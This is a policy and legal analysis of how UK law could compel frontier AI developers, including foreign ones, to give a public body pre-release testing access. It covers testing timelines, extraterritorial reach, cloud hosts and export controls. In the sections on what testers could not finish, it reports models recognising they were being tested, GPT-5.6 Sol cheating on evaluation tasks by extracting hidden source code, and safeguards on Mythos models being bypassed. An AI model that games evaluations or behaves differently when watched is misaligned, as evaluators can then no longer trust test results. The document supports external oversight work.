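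The duty could easily become too broad, because many people publish modified copies of open models. It should cover a modified copy only if it is substantially more capable of serious harm than any model whose weights are already public. Advocates of open models might still object that the rule penalises developers for letting independent researchers study their models. This objection has some force for small developers, whose tests the government could pay for, but less for a large company that already spends months preparing a model for release. Developers abroad might ignore the rule, and it would not affect models already published.

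### What a notice implies

A developer that receives a discretionary notice learns that officials are worried about its model. If the news leaks, investors and rivals will learn this too, perhaps before anyone has tested the model. AISI's staff might hesitate to ask for a notice except in the worst cases, for fear of losing developers' goodwill. Customers might also take the absence of a notice as official approval.

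A standing duty avoids these problems because every qualifying developer gets the same treatment. A hybrid could reduce them by choosing some models at random. For example, if developers notified the public body of 50 models in a year, it might select ten because of worrying results and draw eight of the other 40 by lot. Eight of its 18 notices would imply no particular concern. The random tests would also show whether the body's selection criteria were missing dangerous models.

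A hybrid might look like this, although the wording is only an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

1. A developer must notify the public body of every frontier model that it trains or plans to train, whether or not it intends to release the model.
2. A model is a frontier model if it meets the compute threshold or the capability test in regulations, or if a minister designates it on AISI's advice.
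3. The public body may serve an access notice for any notified model, which it must choose by published criteria or by lot.
4. The public body may serve an access notice for any other model if it has reason to believe that the model may pose a serious risk to public safety or national security.
5. A developer must give the public body access to a frontier model before publishing its weights, even if it has not received a notice.

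Developers would probably object most to paragraph 4, because they could not rule out a notice by staying below the thresholds. Parliament could meet part of that objection by requiring the public body to give its reasons in each notice and to report every year how often it used the power. If most notices came under paragraph 4, ministers would know that the definition in paragraph 2 was out of date.

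## Advance notification and the time needed for testing

A public body may know that a model exists but learn of its launch too late to test it beforehand. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. AISI could still test the model after release, but its findings could not change the safeguards customers got at launch. An access notice would have helped only if the government had learned of the release several weeks earlier.

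### Notification notices for telecoms companies

UK law already requires some companies to warn the government of technical changes. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added section 258A to the law on how the police and intelligence agencies obtain communications. The section lets a minister give a telecoms or postal operator a "notification notice" listing certain kinds of change. The operator must then tell the government about any such change "a reasonable time before" making it. For example, a phone company might have to report plans to keep call records for a shorter time or to shut down a service.

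Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the operator and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate for keeping the operator able to help with warrants and similar demands. The minister therefore cannot use section 258A to learn about dangerous AI models. Only operators that have already given such help can receive a notice. The *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025) regulations require notification only of changes that would materially affect this help. They exempt operators that serve no more than 10,000 people, and software fixes that leave the intended functions unchanged.

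An AI statute could copy the basic idea but would need different details. "A reasonable time" may work for a phone network operator that plans upgrades months ahead, but an AI developer racing a competitor might think four days reasonable, so the statute should set a specific period. An exemption based on users would be useless, because an unreleased model has none. The exemption for fixes would suit a repair to a classifier but not further training, because nobody can be sure that further training leaves a model's other abilities unchanged.

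A notification notice also gives ministers no power to stop the change. The Home Office gave this assurance while the law was before Parliament, according to techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*. The trade association still worried that the reforms could make the UK a less attractive place to offer technology services.

### The EU's two-week rule

The EU's duty to notify applies automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the "high-impact capabilities" condition, or of learning that it will. A model can meet the condition by passing the compute threshold, for example. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

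The notification deadline can fall long before launch. The law firm Steptoe reports that the AI Office expects developers to estimate the compute before starting a large training run, and to notify it if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The reason, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, is that developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance and so can know the total before training ends.

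Early warning matters more if a model can do harm before release. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging during development, though it added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not require developers to tell the Commission when they plan to launch a model. The Commission might know for six months that a model was coming and still have no testers free in the week the developer finished it. A UK statute should therefore require two notifications, one when the developer plans the main training run and another when it sets a launch date. The developer should also have to report any change to that date.

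### How long testers have had

Developers don't always disclose how long outsiders had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most useful collection of published figures. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. It leaves out the many tests of undisclosed length, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

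Access was already short in 2024, when METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and 12 with o1-mini. METR finished three days before launch. The table gives later examples, mostly from the same collection.

| Model and launch | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
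| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten working days |
| | AISI | None |
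| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | Access from 22 days before launch |
| | AISI | Four days of cyber tests, ending four days before launch |

These figures do not show a clear trend, partly because the testers were asking different questions. AISI spent its three days with Opus 4.6 testing only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives the same figure as a minimum that is "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

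### What testers could not finish

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. Its first tests found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo expected designing better experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way.

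AISI found no sabotage in its tests of Opus 4.6, but warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other ways the model might cause harm. When AISI showed the model a real conversation and one from a test, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. More time would have let AISI try more scenarios, but would not by itself have made the tests harder to recognise.

METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's full reasoning and a version without guardrails. METR (2026) wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

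METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The middle estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A longer testing window would make the estimate more robust only if METR used the time to write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

Documents from the developer can partly make up for limited testing time. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. According to Anthropic, METR used its ten working days of API access to run three tests of its own. A notice could require the developer to send such material before testing begins, so that testers can choose their tests in advance. They would still need to check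 the most important results themselves.

### The stages of a test

A full test has about six stages, though some can overlap. During set-up, testers connect the model to their tools and check that everything works. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up GPT-5.6 Sol with its coding software, which probably saved time.

Automated tests come next. How long they take depends on the computing capacity available, but some are slow even with plenty of it. The median GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's simulated company network took 42.6 hours, so a round of attempts run in parallel would still take about two days.

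In expert-led tests, specialists look for problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. CAISI, the US testing centre, had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it on such tests.

Safeguard tests often take several rounds, because after the developer fixes one weakness, the testers look for another. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in this way while testing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

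Testers then have to analyse the results, which includes reading transcripts to check for cheating by the model and software faults. Published dates usually cover testing and analysis together. For example, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings ten days later.

Finally, the developer needs time to reply and fix what it can. Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but fixing a problem that requires further training could take much longer. The findings can be published later. AISI's findings on Anthropic's Mythos model came out six days after the company announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although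 METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. A public body should be able to send its findings to the developer and ministers without waiting for such approval.

### Counting back from launch day

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model on Monday 1 March 2027, and the public body needs 20 working days to test it. The stage lengths below are assumptions, and each stage starts when the previous one ends.

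| Stage | Working days | Dates in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 2 | 1–2 February |
| Automated tests | 5 | 3–9 February |
| Expert-led tests | 4 | 10–15 February |
| Safeguard tests | 4 | 16–19 February |
| Analysis | 2 | 22–23 February |
| Developer's reply and fixes | 3 | 24–26 February |

The developer also needs time to create accounts and reserve computing capacity. If it gets ten working days to do this, the public body must serve its notice by 18 January. If the body needs another ten working days to decide whether to test the model, it must hear about the launch by 4 January, eight weeks beforehand.

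The US government may want access to the model during the same weeks. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised the details in August but had not published them a month later. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with other governments.

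The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House has dropped its September request for US agencies to test models first, so the US and UK governments can now test a model at the same time. Under that request, if a model was ready 30 days before launch and the US review lasted the full 30 days, AISI would have had no time to test it.

### A change ten days before launch

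Now suppose the developer replaces the model with a newly trained version on the morning of 15 February, with ten working days left. The testers have finished the set-up, the automated tests and three of the four days of expert-led work. They have ten days of work still to do, plus whatever they need to repeat. If the developer has to wait for them to finish, the delay in working days is:

delay = days of repeated work + days of unfinished work − days left before launch

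With a fixed window, testing ends on 26 February even if the developer supplies a new version. If the testers start again with the new version, they will not have time for the safeguard tests or the analysis. If they continue with the old one, they will produce a thorough report on a version nobody will use. A developer could exploit this by supplying a well-behaved version first and changing it late in the window.

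If the testing window restarts, the testers repeat all ten days, which delays the launch by ten working days, to 15 March. Restarting gives the most reliable results but discourages repairs, because a developer that found a flaw in the last week could either fix it and delay the launch or keep quiet and launch on time.

With a partial retest, the testers might spend one day on set-up and two on a short selection of the automated tests. If the results are close to the earlier ones, they continue from where they stopped. This delays the launch by three working days, to 4 March. Three spare days in the original timetable would have prevented this delay. The partial retest is the best default, with a full restart only if the short tests show a substantial change.

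### An access notice does not delay a launch by itself

These delays happen only if the law makes the developer wait. Unless it does, an access notice would not stop the developer from launching the model on 1 March while the tests are still running. Parliament would have to add a separate rule, which might look like this (the wording is an illustration, not a proposal from any bill):

1. A developer must notify the public body before it starts the main training run for a frontier model, and again at least 40 working days before the model's external deployment.
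2. An access notice may set a testing window of up to 20 working days, which starts when the testers have working access.
3. The developer must not release the model to anyone outside the company until the testing window ends.
4. If the developer changes the model during the testing window, the public body may extend the window by the time it needs to repeat tests, up to ten working days in total.

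Paragraph 3 creates the delay. With only the other paragraphs, the public body would have a good chance of finishing its tests in time, but no guarantee. The delay ends automatically, so slow testers cannot hold up a launch indefinitely. It ends even if the results are alarming, because blocking the release would require a further power. Paragraph 2 starts the testing window only once access works, because a developer could otherwise use up a week of it by providing a faulty login.

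### The case against a fixed period

Developers release models in quick succession. OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 came out 22 days apart, whereas 20 working days take four weeks. If every release got the full window, the public body would often be testing a model while the developer was finishing its successor. Twenty working days should therefore be a maximum, and a minor update might need only a two-day retest or no notice at all. This depends on the public body having enough staff to decide quickly which updates are minor.

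Competition is a stronger objection. A company that waits four weeks could lose customers to a rival that launches in the meantime. If the same rule covers both companies, neither gains much advantage, and most of the wait can overlap with the developer's own safety tests. But the rule would disadvantage a developer against any rival that UK law could not reach. Waiting also reduces safety if the new model is better protected than the one it replaces, so the public body should be able to end the wait early.

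Developers also have good reason to keep launch dates secret. A leak could help competitors plan their own releases, and could move a listed company's share price. Section 258A is a poor guide because its secrecy rule binds the operator and its staff, not the officials who learn the operator's plans. An AI statute would need to make it an offence for officials and outside testers to disclose a launch date without permission. The developer could also give the date to a few named officials and tell the other officials and testers only which weeks to keep free.

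## Reaching foreign developers and their cloud hosts

Most frontier models belong to companies based outside the UK, and many of the computers that store them are abroad too. Whether an access notice could reach these companies depends on whether Parliament can legislate for what people do abroad, whether the statute in question does so, and whether anyone can enforce the notice if the recipient ignores it.

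UK courts accept that Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote that Parliament could ban smoking in the streets of Paris. English courts would have to apply the ban, but French police would ignore it. International law is stricter and usually requires a link to the country making the rule, such as nationality, presence or effects there. The UK might well breach international law if a British statute ordered a company to do something in the US that American law forbids.

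### When a statute applies abroad

UK courts presume that Parliament did not intend a statute to apply abroad unless its wording, purpose or context shows otherwise. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the UK subsidiary of KBR, an American company. The subsidiary handed over some documents but said KBR held the rest. In July 2017 two KBR executives flew to London for a meeting, where they said their board needed time to consider the SFO's request. The SFO had drafted a notice that morning in case this happened. It filled in one executive's name and handed her the notice, which demanded material held in the US. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse was a crime.

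The High Court upheld the Serious Fraud Office's notice because KBR, a foreign company, had a "sufficient connection" with the UK. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The statute did not mention foreign companies' documents abroad, and Parliament had created a separate system for obtaining evidence through other governments, with safeguards on how investigators use that evidence. The court thought Parliament was unlikely to have wanted the Serious Fraud Office to bypass that system. It also refused to read a "sufficient connection" test into the statute, because that would mean rewriting it.

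The ruling has limits that matter for AI. Both sides agreed that a British company would have had to produce documents it held abroad. The court also did not address foreign companies that have an office or do business in the UK, because KBR's parent had no office there and did no business there.

In *Jimenez* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that HMRC could send a notice to a UK taxpayer living abroad, asking for information to check his tax position. The Supreme Court later distinguished *Jimenez* on two grounds, which the Court of Appeal summarised in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). HMRC could use its power only on people who might owe UK tax, and ignoring the notice was not a crime.

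The Volkswagen case was about the information notices the CMA sends under section 26 of the Competition Act. In 2022 the CMA suspected several carmakers of running a cartel over the recycling of old vehicles. It sent notices to the UK subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen, their German parents and every other company in each group. BMW's subsidiary said it had no access to its parent's documents. The parent refused to respond further and said that voluntary compliance might breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 a day until it complied.

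The Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court, sitting together, called the CMA's reading of section 26 "aggressively extraterritorial" and ruled against it. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, reasoning that because the Competition Act bans foreign cartels that companies carry out in the UK, the power to investigate should reach as far as the ban. Otherwise conspirators could avoid investigation by meeting abroad. The CMA accepted that it could never raid offices in another country and might struggle to enforce a notice there, but the judges held that these practical problems did not show that Parliament had withheld the power. BMW and Volkswagen then took the case to the Supreme Court, whose case page for *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG v Competition and Markets Authority* lists no outcome.

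An AI statute that allowed notices to "any person" would have a weaker claim to apply abroad than the Competition Act. The Court of Appeal inferred the reach of section 26 of that Act from the ban the section helps to enforce. If Parliament created only a power to demand access, with no wider rules about the models themselves, the courts would have no such ban to rely on. A criminal penalty for refusal would make them even more reluctant to apply the power abroad.

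The reach of data protection law instead depends on whom a company's activities affect. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company, £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents from the internet for a facial recognition database. Clearview's customers were all foreign police forces and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner nevertheless had jurisdiction, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law covers the monitoring of people's behaviour in the UK, and the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) held that it also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by someone else. The Upper Tribunal sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back to the lower tribunal, and in December 2025 it gave Clearview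 permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

*Clearview* supports the idea that Parliament can regulate a company for what it does to people in the UK, even if the company has no office or customers there. But Clearview had already collected images of people in the UK. An unreleased model may not have affected anyone there yet, so an AI statute would have to base jurisdiction on the developer's plans or on the risk the model poses.

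### Putting the reach in writing

Parliament can avoid most of this argument by stating how far a power extends. After the CMA lost in the lower courts, the government amended the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill to confirm that the CMA's information powers apply abroad, according to the law firm Ashurst. Under the resulting Act, the CMA can send a section 26 notice to someone outside the UK if it is investigating that person's activities or the person has a "UK connection", which includes carrying on business in the UK.

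The Online Safety Act expressly covers services provided from abroad. A service has the necessary links with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is a target market for it. It can also qualify if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

An AI statute could combine these approaches. The wording below is again only an illustration:

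1. The public body may give an access notice to a developer outside the UK if the developer carries on business in the UK, or has made or intends to make a frontier model available to people in the UK.
2. The notice may cover a model wherever anyone stores or runs it.
3. A UK company in the developer's group must provide any access to the model that its staff have or could obtain.
4. A developer covered by paragraph 1 that has no UK office must appoint someone in the UK to receive notices.

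Paragraph 1 does not cover a foreign developer that does no business in the UK and does not share its model with anyone. Parliament could cover that developer by adding a test based on risk to people in the UK, but almost any frontier model in the world might then qualify. Other governments would object, and some might claim the same right over models built in London.

Paragraph 4 deals with service, the formal delivery of a notice. The SFO handed papers to a visiting executive, but that works only when an executive happens to visit. The EU's AI Act already requires many developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so most large companies would know what to do.

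### Ofcom and 4chan

A notice can be valid in UK law but achieve very little abroad. Ofcom had this problem with 4chan, an anonymous American message board. About 1.4 million of its 20 million monthly visitors are in the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*.

In 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice asking for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. The penalties Ofcom threatened included a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover and up to two years in prison, according to 4chan's account, quoted in Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants*. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not providing the information, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Ofcom imposed another £520,000 in fines in March 2026, mostly for failing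 to check users' ages. When Ofcom later renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

Meanwhile, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington. Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025) explains that they wanted the court to declare, in effect, that the Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them. The judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because foreign government bodies are generally immune from lawsuits in the US, and he found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not as a business. Curcio quotes a passage describing the forums' attempt to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

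US law may well protect 4chan if Ofcom ever tries to collect its fines in the US. The judge did not decide whether the fines were enforceable, but he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Preston Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes both remarks. An AI developer might find it harder than a message board to argue that a British notice violated its freedom of speech, but it could make the argument about penalties just as easily.

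On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way of collecting fines, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money". According to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026), she also said that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines imposed under the Act since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged.

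These figures overstate foreign companies' defiance because companies that comply are not fined. Preston Byrne, a critic of Ofcom, says that it has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. Large companies with a business to protect in the UK tend to challenge orders in British courts instead. Meta, TikTok and X challenged notices from February 2026 in which Ofcom asked, among other things, how many users had seen harmful content. They lost in the High Court in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the court rejected all five grounds, including the claim that Ofcom had exceeded its powers under section 100 of the Online Safety Act.

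Most frontier developers resemble Meta more than 4chan, so delay is probably a greater danger than defiance. The challenge to Ofcom's notices took about eight months. In BMW's dispute with the CMA, more than 21 months passed between the first notice and the Court of Appeal's judgment. A developer could release several models in that time. An AI statute would therefore need to make developers comply during a challenge, unless a court orders otherwise.

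Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, could make enforcement harder. They would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, letting Americans sue foreign regulators over certain orders. Tsai quotes a description of GRANITE as a shield against foreign censorship. A demand to test an AI model is not obviously censorship, but an American judge might decide that it is.

### Three kinds of developer

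Google DeepMind is the easiest developer to reach because it has its headquarters and a large research laboratory in London. A notice to its UK company would not need to apply abroad, but that company may not control the model. If Google's American business owns a Gemini model and stores it on American computers, the UK company might give the same answer as BMW's subsidiary. That answer would be less convincing if researchers in London used the model every day. But Google could withdraw their access from California, so an AI statute should stop a corporate group from doing this to avoid a notice.

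A notice to the whole corporate group might also work. The CMA can serve section 26 notices on any company in a group, wherever it is, according to Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA*. This power depends on the Competition Act's use of "undertaking", which means a whole business however many companies it contains, so an AI statute would need similar wording. BMW's appeal to the Supreme Court concerns whether one company in a group must produce documents that it has no legal right to obtain.

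OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices but train their models mainly in the US. Their UK companies may have no right to access an unreleased model, so the notice should go to the American parent. If the parent sells API access to British customers, there is a good argument that it does business in the UK, and the ruling in *KBR* does not protect it. The London office can receive the notice, and a British court could act against its bank account or payments from UK customers.

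The European Commission has similarly relied on local offices. It told the OECD in 2018 that it had so far not enforced procedural fines against companies outside the European Economic Area. It often sent its requests to a European subsidiary instead and required the subsidiary to answer for the whole group.

An American developer could still face conflicting pressure from two governments. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. The request was not binding, but developers might have followed it even if a British notice had required them to give access under UK law, because the White House has far more influence over their business.

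The hardest case is a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and has no office, staff or paying customers in the UK. Parliament could cover it on the ground that people in the UK will be able to download the model. But the developer could ignore an order to appoint a UK representative as easily as it could ignore the notice. It would have no UK assets to seize, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the penalty, and a Chinese export ban might forbid it to comply. If the developer ignored the notice, AISI would be unable to test the model before release, but could still download the published weights and test them without the developer's cooperation.

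### What a host could hand over

If a developer refuses access, the public body might turn to the cloud company that stores the model. This might still work if the company's computers are abroad. According to Travers Smith, nobody in the carmakers' case disputed that the UK subsidiaries had to produce foreign documents under their control. A UK cloud company would therefore struggle to refuse just because it kept a file in Ireland. It could more plausibly argue that the file belongs to its customer and that the company cannot read it.

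A host physically possesses the disks, but a developer normally encrypts its weights. What the host can provide depends on who controls the key.

| Who controls the key | What the host could provide |
|---|---|
| The host | A readable copy of the weights |
| The developer, using a key service that the host runs | Possibly a readable copy, depending on how the service works |
| The developer, on its own systems | An encrypted file |

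Even in the last case, the computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A host's engineers might be able to copy them from memory then, unless the chips hide the data from the host. An order to do this would amount to making the host hack its own customer. After the Privacy International case, a court would expect Parliament to authorise that in very clear words.

Cloud contracts usually bar the host from viewing or disclosing a customer's data unless the law requires it, and hosts often promise to warn the customer first. The warning would give the developer time to go to court or move the model. Parliament could protect the host from claims for breach of contract in the UK, but not in California.

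American law is a bigger obstacle. The Stored Communications Act restricts what US cloud companies can disclose from the data they store or process for customers, and it has no exception for demands from a British regulator. The Act protects the contents of "communications", which a host might argue include the weights a developer has uploaded. The law is uncertain enough that few hosts would risk disclosing them.

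The UK and the US have an agreement that avoids these restrictions in criminal cases. Since October 2022, British authorities have been able to send certain orders directly to American technology companies instead of going through the US government. The agreement does not cover access notices, because it applies only to serious crime, broadly meaning offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and training a powerful model is not a crime. British authorities also cannot use it to target American companies or people in the US, which rules out most frontier developers.

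Amending the agreement alone would not fix this, because the US statute that authorises it, the CLOUD Act of 2018, contains the same restrictions. Congress would have to change the Act or create a separate scheme for testing AI models.

### What to ask a host for instead

A host can provide useful information without opening a customer's files. Its billing records show who rented its chips, how many and for how long. For example, if a customer used 20,000 chips for 150 days and each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be just over 10^26 operations, enough to cross California's threshold for a frontier model. If the public body had received no notification of a large training run, it could use these records to identify the customer and ask about the work.

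The UK already regulates cloud companies' security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, also covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if they serve only their owner's business, according to Travers Smith. It applied to companies providing these services in the UK, even those established elsewhere. An AI statute could use these definitions to decide which hosts must keep records of large training runs and hand them over on request.

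Notices to cloud hosts would not cover every case. A developer can divide its work among several hosts, or train abroad with a host that has no business in the UK. Google and Meta own many of their data centres, so they could be both the developer and the host.

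## Export controls and security limits on handing over weights

A UK access notice could order a developer to hand over weights that its own government forbids it to send abroad. Suppose the public body gives an American developer ten working days to deliver a copy of a model, so that AISI can test it with classified questions. Before the deadline, the US Commerce Department tells the developer that it needs a licence to share the model with any foreigner. The developer could not then meet its legal duty in the UK without breaking American law. It would almost certainly obey American law, because most of its staff and computers are in the US.

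### US controls on weights since 2025

In its last days in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Officials would presume approval for the UK and 17 other allies and partners, and refusal for all other destinations.

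A UK organisation could often have avoided the licence. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains an exception that allowed exports of weights to organisations headquartered in close allies if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The rule also covered weights trained outside the US on controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions, so it could have applied to a model that Google DeepMind trained in London.

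Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the special classification for weights was also removed. The replacement rule covers chips and remote access to them. In early December 2026, no general US rule appeared to require a licence to send a closed model's weights to the UK.

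### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed their hacking abilities. The order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

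Two weeks later the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost access to Mythos that month, days after Anthropic had offered it following weeks of negotiations.

The order's legal basis was weak in places. The department cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress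 was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests it might not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the courts may never settle the legal question now that the restrictions are gone.

The inclusion of API access is the most troublesome part for an access notice. Under an order like this, AISI's staff would need a licence to send the model even one prompt, whether they were in London or had travelled to San Francisco. Leaving the weights on the developer's computers avoids an export only under the department's older interpretation. The June order also covered transfers within a country, so AISI might have needed permission to give GCHQ a copy that AISI already held.

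Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government does not publish these letters. AISI might first hear of one when a developer refuses a notice.

### Chinese export controls

A Chinese developer could face a similar conflict. China keeps a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to the licensed group, including ones for recommending content and understanding speech. Chinese officials might argue that one of these entries covers a frontier model, so a developer could need their permission to install the model on a British government computer.

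AISI could keep downloading published Chinese models. But if it served a notice a month before publication, the developer would have to export the weights, because they would not yet be public.

### Sending a model back from the UK

UK export law matters if AISI returns a copy of a model's weights, especially one it has changed. The Export Control Order 2008 covers electronic transfers of listed software and technology as well as physical goods. The lists do not appear to include model weights as such, so AISI could probably return an ordinary model to California without a licence.

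It is less certain whether export controls cover a model that AISI had fine-tuned for hacking, because the control lists include software specially designed or modified to generate or deliver "intrusion software". Even if the model were listed, a general licence allows exports of most listed civilian technology to the US. AISI could avoid the question by deleting its copy and sending only its findings, but it would have to check those too, because a transcript explaining how to make a nerve agent could itself be controlled technology.

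### Foreign law as an excuse

English courts can order someone to produce documents even when foreign law forbids it. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank argued that disclosing its customers' details in a lawsuit would break Iranian law. The Court of Appeal upheld an order to disclose them, with restrictions on who could see them. Courts in such cases weigh the actual risk of prosecution against the importance of the documents. A developer under a US export order would have a stronger argument than the bank, because the US government enforces its export laws and a wilful breach can carry up to 20 years in prison.

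Those principles come from lawsuits between two parties. For regulators' notices, Parliament often provides a defence of "reasonable excuse" without saying whether foreign law counts. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, by contrast, requires anyone deciding whether a foreign telecoms company can reasonably carry out an interception warrant to consider the law where the company is based and whether it could help without breaking that law.

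The UK would find it hard to justify dismissing foreign prohibitions altogether, since it has a similar power. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people in the UK to give certain commercial documents to foreign authorities.

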